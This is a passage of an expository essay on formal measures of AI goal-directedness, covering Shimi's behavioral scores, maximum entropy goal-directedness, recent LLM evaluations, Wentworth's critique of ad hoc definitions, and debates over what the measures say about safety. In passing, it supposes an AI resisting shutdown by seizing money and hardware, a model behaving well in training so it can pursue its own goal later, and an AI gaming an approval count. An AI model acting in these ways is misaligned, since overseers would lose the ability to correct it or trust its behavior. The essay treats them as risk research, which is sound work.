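In the top row, which uses Shimi's own reward, the best value is negative, so a mistake produces a negative deviation. If the score subtracts the deviation from 1, as in the reconstruction above, waiting scores 1.5 and the correct step scores 1. The goal would then seem to explain a system better the more the system waited. With a constant of 100, waiting and stepping score almost the same, and nearly any behavior looks well explained.

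Such a constant could easily come in by accident, for example if someone setting up the training adds a prize of 100 points for arriving. In the corridor, the prize adds 100 to every action value, provided that $\mu$ always arrives eventually. This doesn't change which route is best, but it can change whether $\mu$ counts as $n$ times better than random action. From the four cells outside the goal, random action takes 22.5 steps on average and the best policy takes 2.5, so random action loses nine times as many points. With the prize, random action returns 77.5 on average and the best policy returns 97.5, so no policy qualifies if $n$ is 2.

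Wentworth also noted that multiplying the values by a constant should not change the score. The formula meets this requirement for positive constants, because the factor cancels. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst actions would stop an added constant from changing the score, but the score would then depend on which bad actions are available. In cell 3 the worst action is stepping away from the mark, worth -4, so the deviation for waiting would be 1/2 whatever constant was added. If the cell also had a button that took away 100 points, pressing it would be worth -102, and the deviation for waiting would fall to 1/100, though the values of waiting and stepping would not have changed. Wentworth took this kind of arbitrariness as a sign of a wider problem with Shimi's formulas.

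### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A later behavioral measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), avoids the problem with constants. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which also starts from Dennett's intentional stance. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

To avoid assuming that only optimal systems have goals, they build one model for every level of success that is possible. At each level, they take the policy that achieves that expected utility and is otherwise as random as it can be, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. For a single decision in situation $s$, these policies have the form

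$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\, q(s,d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\, q(s,d')}}$$

where $q(s,d)$ is the expected utility of option $d$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favors better options. At zero it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever model best predicts the system:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{\text{decisions}}\left(\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{\text{number of options}}\right)\right]$$

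The main example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does too, and the model's average log probability for the mouse's move is -0.50. For a random guess, the average is -0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

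Adding a constant $c$ to the utility multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\beta c}$, which cancels. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score either, because halving $\beta$ then gives the same policy. An older technique that MacDermott and colleagues adapted doesn't make this adjustment, so for the mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the utility would move the accuracy of the prediction from -0.13 to -0.018. They proved that MEG stays the same under any shift or rescaling, even one that reverses the sign. As a result, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. They defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and suggest that anyone who wants to separate the two cases put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

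They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. In one experiment, they made the best policy act at random between 10% and 90% of the time. MEG fell toward zero as the randomness increased, both for the actual reward and when they searched among utility functions represented by a small neural network for the one that best explained the agent.

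The other experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. MEG for the actual reward fell as the goal became easier, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This serves the same purpose as Shimi's triviality deduction but needs no threshold. MEG for the best-fitting utility function, however, stayed high. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares explained its behavior better. Collman's worry about "bananas or chess" has a similar answer, because a system that only ever fetches bananas gives stronger evidence for the goal "bananas" than for the broader one.

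MEG has no counterpart to Shimi's simple program. It compares the goal only with random choice, so in the corridor R gets full credit for "right end" at every step, although one fixed action completely explains its behavior. Shimi tried to catch this case with his comparison, though he left the limit on the program's length unsettled.

Shah's argument about utility functions also applies when the search is wide enough. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, every policy that doesn't act at random gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues say this is why measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would reveal little. They prevent the problem by letting the user choose which variables the utility can depend on, such as the agent's position but not its moves. They note that one could instead penalize complex utility functions, which is closer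 to Shimi's approach of admitting only goals simpler than the system.

MEG also covers only the situations the system gets into. Two policies that are almost identical but choose differently at the start may spend their time in different places and get very different scores. Shimi's scores should be less sensitive to this because they give every starting state equal weight. But computing them requires the complete behavior, whereas MacDermott and colleagues can estimate MEG from a sample of runs if they can also try other policies in the same environment. They expect even this estimation to become intractable in large problems.

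### Criticism and tests since 2025

Rajcic and Søgaard aim much of their criticism of behavioral measures at MEG. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese, where searching and wandering do equally well and MEG gives every policy zero. They consider the definition too permissive because zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed. That reading of a zero score seems strained, but the example does expose a gap, since a mouse that searches every corner for absent cheese is trying hard and still scores zero.

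In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models its choices. But its MEG score seems to be zero, because if every policy gets the same utility, the most random one is the only model available.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry, and its behavior in one grid won't show which. Shimi's many environments could distinguish some of these goals, but only if they included a grid with other food. They also add a second mouse that competes for the cheese. What each mouse should do then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the methods Rajcic and Søgaard consider for working this out quickly become unmanageable as the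 number of possible decisions grows.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, including Shah, returned to the problem that *Focus* had raised in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They compare a model's performance on a task with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it did as well as those abilities allow, 0 means that it did no better than random action, and a score above 1 suggests that the researchers underestimated its abilities. In one task, a model builds a tower from blocks. A model that is poor at measuring the blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has. Rajcic and Søgaard thought that this approach could in principle deal with their pathological cases. It replaces Shimi's vague set of trained policies with abilities that researchers can test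 separately. But it requires knowing which abilities a task needs, and it takes the goal as given, so it can't discover an unknown one.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared language model agents with the optimal policy in grid mazes. It measured how often the agents chose optimal actions and, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, how far their action probabilities differed from the optimal policy's. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite even when one policy never takes an action that the other does. Shimi had suggested a related measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, for systems that act at random, but worried that it could become infinite in such cases. The agents chose fewer optimal actions in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles, while distance from the goal mattered mainly in the larger grids. An agent that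 tries equally hard in every maze would also make more mistakes in harder ones, so these results don't show that the agents cared less about the goal there.

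## Objections to the proposal and what Shimi took back

### Whether the scores are sufficient

In the comments on *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, Wentworth objected first to the title. Shimi had argued that each score was relevant to goal-directedness, but not that together the scores captured everything relevant. Wentworth thought this gap was visible in the formulas. The explainability score takes maximums and averages, for example, and he saw no reason it shouldn't use a weighted average or a logarithm instead.

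A proof of sufficiency would have to cover cases like these two programs in the five-cell corridor. One walks to cell 5 and waits there. The other walks to cell 5 and then paces between cells 5 and 4 forever, unless it started on cell 5, in which case it waits. The generalization and efficiency scores depend only on whether and when a system first reaches a goal. Both programs first reach each cell at the same time, so these scores are identical for every goal. Yet the first program looks more like it has the goal of being on cell 5. Only the explainability scores can distinguish the two programs, and the score for a given goal can do so only on runs that never reach that goal, because a run ends when the system reaches it.

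Shimi replied that he did know what a sufficient statistic was, which probably made him "even more guilty". He doubted that any argument could show that the scores were literally sufficient. He had meant that they seemed enough, in a vague and intuitive way, to address basically any question about goals. He still thought the claim was worth making because people could test it by taking a question about goals, checking whether the scores were enough to study it, and looking for what was missing if they weren't.

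This did not satisfy Wentworth, who pointed out that adding a constant to the action values changes the explainability score. He asked Shimi not to focus on that one flaw. He argued that if several formulas for quantifying a concept all seem plausible but disagree with each other, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody yet understands the concept well enough to say which. Until someone does, each formula is only a proxy, a measure that tracks the concept in most cases but fails to in others. Wentworth compared the scores to measuring how good an AI's actions are by counting how often a person presses an approval button. The count may be informative until the AI starts trying to raise it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines optimize for it.

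Shimi had intended the scores as an aid to thinking, but people might still optimize them. Anyone who looks for less goal-directed designs, as Shah suggested, would be selecting systems for low scores. Everitt and his coauthors also mention in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that developers who wanted more autonomous models could train them to score higher on such a measure.

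Shimi and Wentworth then talked privately, and Shimi reported in the thread that he now agreed. He compared the arguments for a formula to a set of equations, and the formula to a solution. If the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to pick one and call it *the* solution. He said he had spent the last few days looking for arguments about generalization, efficiency and explainability that would rule out all but one formula.

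### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, developed the point in an essay, *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, and credited Shimi with the comparison to equations. The essay tells an invented story about engineers at Bell Telephone who are building a secure communication system for the military. They want the signals an enemy can pick up to contain no information about the secret message, so they need a way to measure information. They try the square of the correlation coefficient:

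$$\rho(X,Y)^2=\frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)^2}{\text{Var}(X)\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

This seems sensible. It is symmetric, easy to calculate, and 0 when neither variable contains information about the other. If it is 1, each variable determines the other. But when the engineers make the correlation between message and signal zero, the enemy can still read the messages.

One of the essay's readers gave an example of a signal that fully reveals a secret but has zero correlation with it. The signal is -2, -1, 1 or 2, each equally likely, and the secret is the square of the signal. The correlation is zero because the secret is as likely to be large when the signal is negative as when it is positive.

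Wentworth argues that the engineers' reasons for using correlation apply to other formulas too. They could have exponentiated both variables and used $\rho(e^X,e^Y)^2$, which has the same properties but is slightly harder to calculate. In the example, this gives about 0.14 instead of 0. The signal carries the same information in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an arbitrary choice of formula.

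In the story, the mathematician Claude Shannon suggests mutual information instead:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to communicate $X$, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average number needed if the receiver already knows $Y$. Mutual information is the number of bits saved by knowing $Y$. In the example, the secret is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so communicating it takes one bit, or none if the receiver has the signal. The mutual information is therefore one bit, and it stays one bit after applying the exponential function. According to Wentworth, the argument about saved bits fully determines the formula, which is why the engineers can rely on it when someone is trying to break their system.

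Even mutual information doesn't fit every use of the word "information". One reader noted that a channel that hashes every message can have perfect mutual information between input and output and still be useless for communicating, because a hash is practically impossible to reverse. Another reader pointed out that learning whether a number between 1 and 10 is even and learning whether it is above 5 each provide one bit, but the second is much more useful to someone whose decision depends on the number's size. Wentworth replied that size usually matters more because it affects more of the world. The height of a brick wall affects what fits in the room and whose yard is in shadow, while hardly anything depends on whether the number of rows is even. That seems right, but it means choosing a measure involves asking what people will use it for.

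### Whether there is a single formula to find

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that an objective measure of goal-directedness exists. They argue that, under Dennett's intentional stance, several goals may each predict a system's behavior well in their own context, and nothing makes one of them the true goal. On this view, a score measures how well a modeling framework fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the framework.

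They don't think looking inside the system avoids the problem. Different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behavior, and part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

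This experiment is weak evidence that networks do not encode their goals. The weights determine everything such a network does, so someone could presumably identify its task by running it on examples of both tasks. The classifiers' failure may only mean that raw weights are hard to read. Rajcic and Søgaard were criticizing a method by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who had used activations, the values inside a network while it is running.

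If Rajcic and Søgaard are right about objectivity, no formula can compute a system's true degree of goal-directedness from the system alone. But Wentworth's standard doesn't require one. Even mutual information has a fixed value only after someone specifies how probable the different messages and signals are. A formula for goal-directedness could likewise give a single answer for each combination of system, candidate goal and way of modeling the situation. MEG already works somewhat like this. MacDermott and colleagues recommend interpreting it as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may only reflect a poor choice of variables.

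Ties are harder to deal with, such as when "this piece of cheese" and "any cheese" predict a mouse's behavior equally well. The best answer may then be a set of goals, which Wentworth's account allows. When a reader asked why there should be only one correct metric, Wentworth answered that equations can also describe a whole line or sphere, which is fine if that is what someone wants to describe, but he objects to picking one circle on the sphere without a reason.

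### Whether lower scores mean safer systems

Another commenter on Shimi's post, apparently Koen Holtman since he refers to a paper on "counterfactual planning" as his own, asked whether a lower score was meant to imply more safety. He said he could see no obvious connection. He also found Shah's use of "goal-directed" confusing. As he read it, a system that behaves more unpredictably in new situations is less goal-directed, and less goal-directed systems are supposed to be safer. He preferred to call every AI agent goal-directed, because people build agents to pursue goals they have.

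Shimi answered that whether a less goal-directed system is safer depends on what "safer" means. Such a system should be less likely to steal money to buy hardware and hire "goons" so that nobody can shut it down, but not necessarily less likely to do something unexpected and counterproductive. Shimi read Shah as saying only that many of the specific dangers people discuss depend on a goal, not that systems without goals would be safe. Without a goal, the remaining problems would mostly resemble an automated car running people over because it mistakes them for part of the road.

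Shimi also didn't want to reduce safety to one number, because he thought the pattern of scores across many goals would be more informative. For example, he suggested that a system is more at risk of the problems Shah described if one goal has far more generalization than any other.

This test could miss the systems that cause the most concern. If an AI reliably secures its power supply and then reaches its final goal, the two goals will generalize similarly, like neighboring cells in the corridor, unless their triviality differs a lot. The more reliably a system pursues such an intermediate goal, the less likely one goal is to stand out.

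MacDermott and colleagues proved a related result for MEG. If a system's decisions can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the target. They see this as an advantage, because evidence of a distant goal should already be visible in how the system acts on nearer ones. Someone worried about what an AI will do next year could examine its goals for tomorrow. For Shimi's purpose, looking for a chain of nearer goals leading to a distant one would make more sense than looking for a single dominant goal.

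Holtman suggested measuring other things, including indifference, meaning that a system has no incentive to control something, such as its off switch. He also mentioned power and short planning horizons. Of these, only a short planning horizon seemed to him to resemble a lack of goal-directedness, and Shimi's scores leave out far-sightedness.

### Starting from intuitions or from applications

The dispute about method began with the literature review. Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, commented that he would rather look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and that if there was none, the arguments were wrong. Shah took a similar view when he summarized the review in his newsletter. He accepted that the review's tests might help people search for definitions, but he would choose the definition that makes the risk argument work best.

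Shimi thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition could make the arguments work. He preferred to formalize the cluster of ideas people already had in mind and then check whether the arguments held. If they failed, he would count that as strong evidence against them in general. Kokotajlo answered that trying hard to find a concept that makes the arguments work would be better evidence.

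Shimi then wrote a post against what he called the backward approach, which starts from the risk arguments and works back to the concept they depend on. He had tried it on Omohundro's arguments that AI systems will tend to improve themselves and become more rational. Both arguments seemed to rely only on the idea that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goal. Since this was the idea he was trying to define, he concluded that the arguments added nothing and that he should work forward from intuitions.

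Shimi gave up much of this position in the comments. Kokotajlo worried that testing definitions against intuitions might rule out some that work well for the risk arguments. Shimi agreed that such a definition would be fine even if it violated some intuitions. Ngo doubted that the two approaches were distinct, since someone whose intuitions are about superintelligent machines is already thinking about the risk arguments. Ngo also saw no reason to expect a formal definition of agency, any more than of tables or democracy. He would treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and ask which ones are useful to include. Shimi conceded that his distinction had "felt shakier by the day", but he still hoped to find a core concept and adapt it to alignment.

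Shimi fully reversed his position later in 2021, writing in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* that he had been wrong to reject the backward approach. He thanked Wentworth for pressing him to start from applications. Wentworth advised working through at least three uses of a concept, as different from each other as possible, and then looking for a definition that fits them all. He compared this to triangulating a point on a map.

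Shimi chose four applications:

- **Convergent subgoals.** Goal-directedness should be necessary for having subgoals such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, though it need not be sufficient. A system with little goal-directedness should therefore have none.
- **Replacing optimal policies.** Researchers often use a perfect policy to represent an AI with a goal, but for most real tasks nobody can build one. If a danger arises only with perfect policies, studying it is probably a waste of time. If it also arises with merely competent ones, people who expect it only at perfection will notice it too late. The definition should therefore cover competent but imperfect systems without covering every policy.
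- **Inner alignment.** *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and coauthors, warns that training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, possibly one its developers didn't intend. Shimi expected some dangerous systems to have no such search inside them. He wanted goal-directedness to be sufficient for the paper's arguments to apply, so that they would cover these systems too.
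- **Approval-directed systems.** Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed AI that does whatever its overseer would approve of. Such a system should come out as less goal-directed than one that simply maximizes something. Shimi shared this intuition but hadn't found a convincing way to explain it.

Shimi did not check his scores against these constraints, and at least two of the constraints pose problems for them. The generalization score is too low for players who often lose, but Shimi said he wanted the second application to include the average chess player. As for approval, suppose the state of the environment records whether the overseer approved of the last action. "Reach a state with approval" is then a goal in Shimi's sense, and a system that reliably gets approval scores highly on it. This system might well score as no less goal-directed than a maximizer.

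The third constraint is also very demanding. Some arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, especially those about a model that behaves well during training so it can pursue its own goal later, assume that the model cares about what happens after training. A system could pursue its goals capably without looking that far ahead, so goal-directedness would be sufficient for those arguments only if its definition included far-sightedness.

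In a post on the dangers of formalizing too soon, Shimi gave his scores as an example of "obsessive formalization", in which a researcher rushes to an ad hoc formula, then studies the formula and forgets the idea it was supposed to capture. He traced the habit to his training in theoretical computer science, where mathematics looks more like real work than discussion does. He still considered formalization invaluable, and encouraged researchers from philosophy and most of the social sciences to do more of it. He thought the only useful result of his mistake was Wentworth's essay.

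### Later influence

Shimi promised that the next posts in the sequence would apply the scores to questions about explainability, convergent subgoals and inner alignment. Those posts don't seem to have appeared. When a commenter asked for a retrospective on his work on goal-directedness, Shimi said he could probably write one after some rereading, but he doesn't seem to have done so.

The proposal has also had little apparent influence on later research. Neither MacDermott and colleagues nor Rajcic and Søgaard cite Shimi, although both papers deal with behavioral measures. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* doesn't mention him in its overview of recent attempts to define and measure goal-directedness.

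Everitt and his coauthors cite the literature review but not the scores. They name the review, along with MEG, as an example of work that often equates goal-directedness with performance and ignores differences in ability. This is a little unfair to the review, which allowed for bad players who want to win, though it did tie goal-directedness to efficiency. The criticism applies better to the scores. Everitt and his coauthors' results show why the distinction matters. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Someone who looked only at the towers could easily conclude that the models were bad at measuring.
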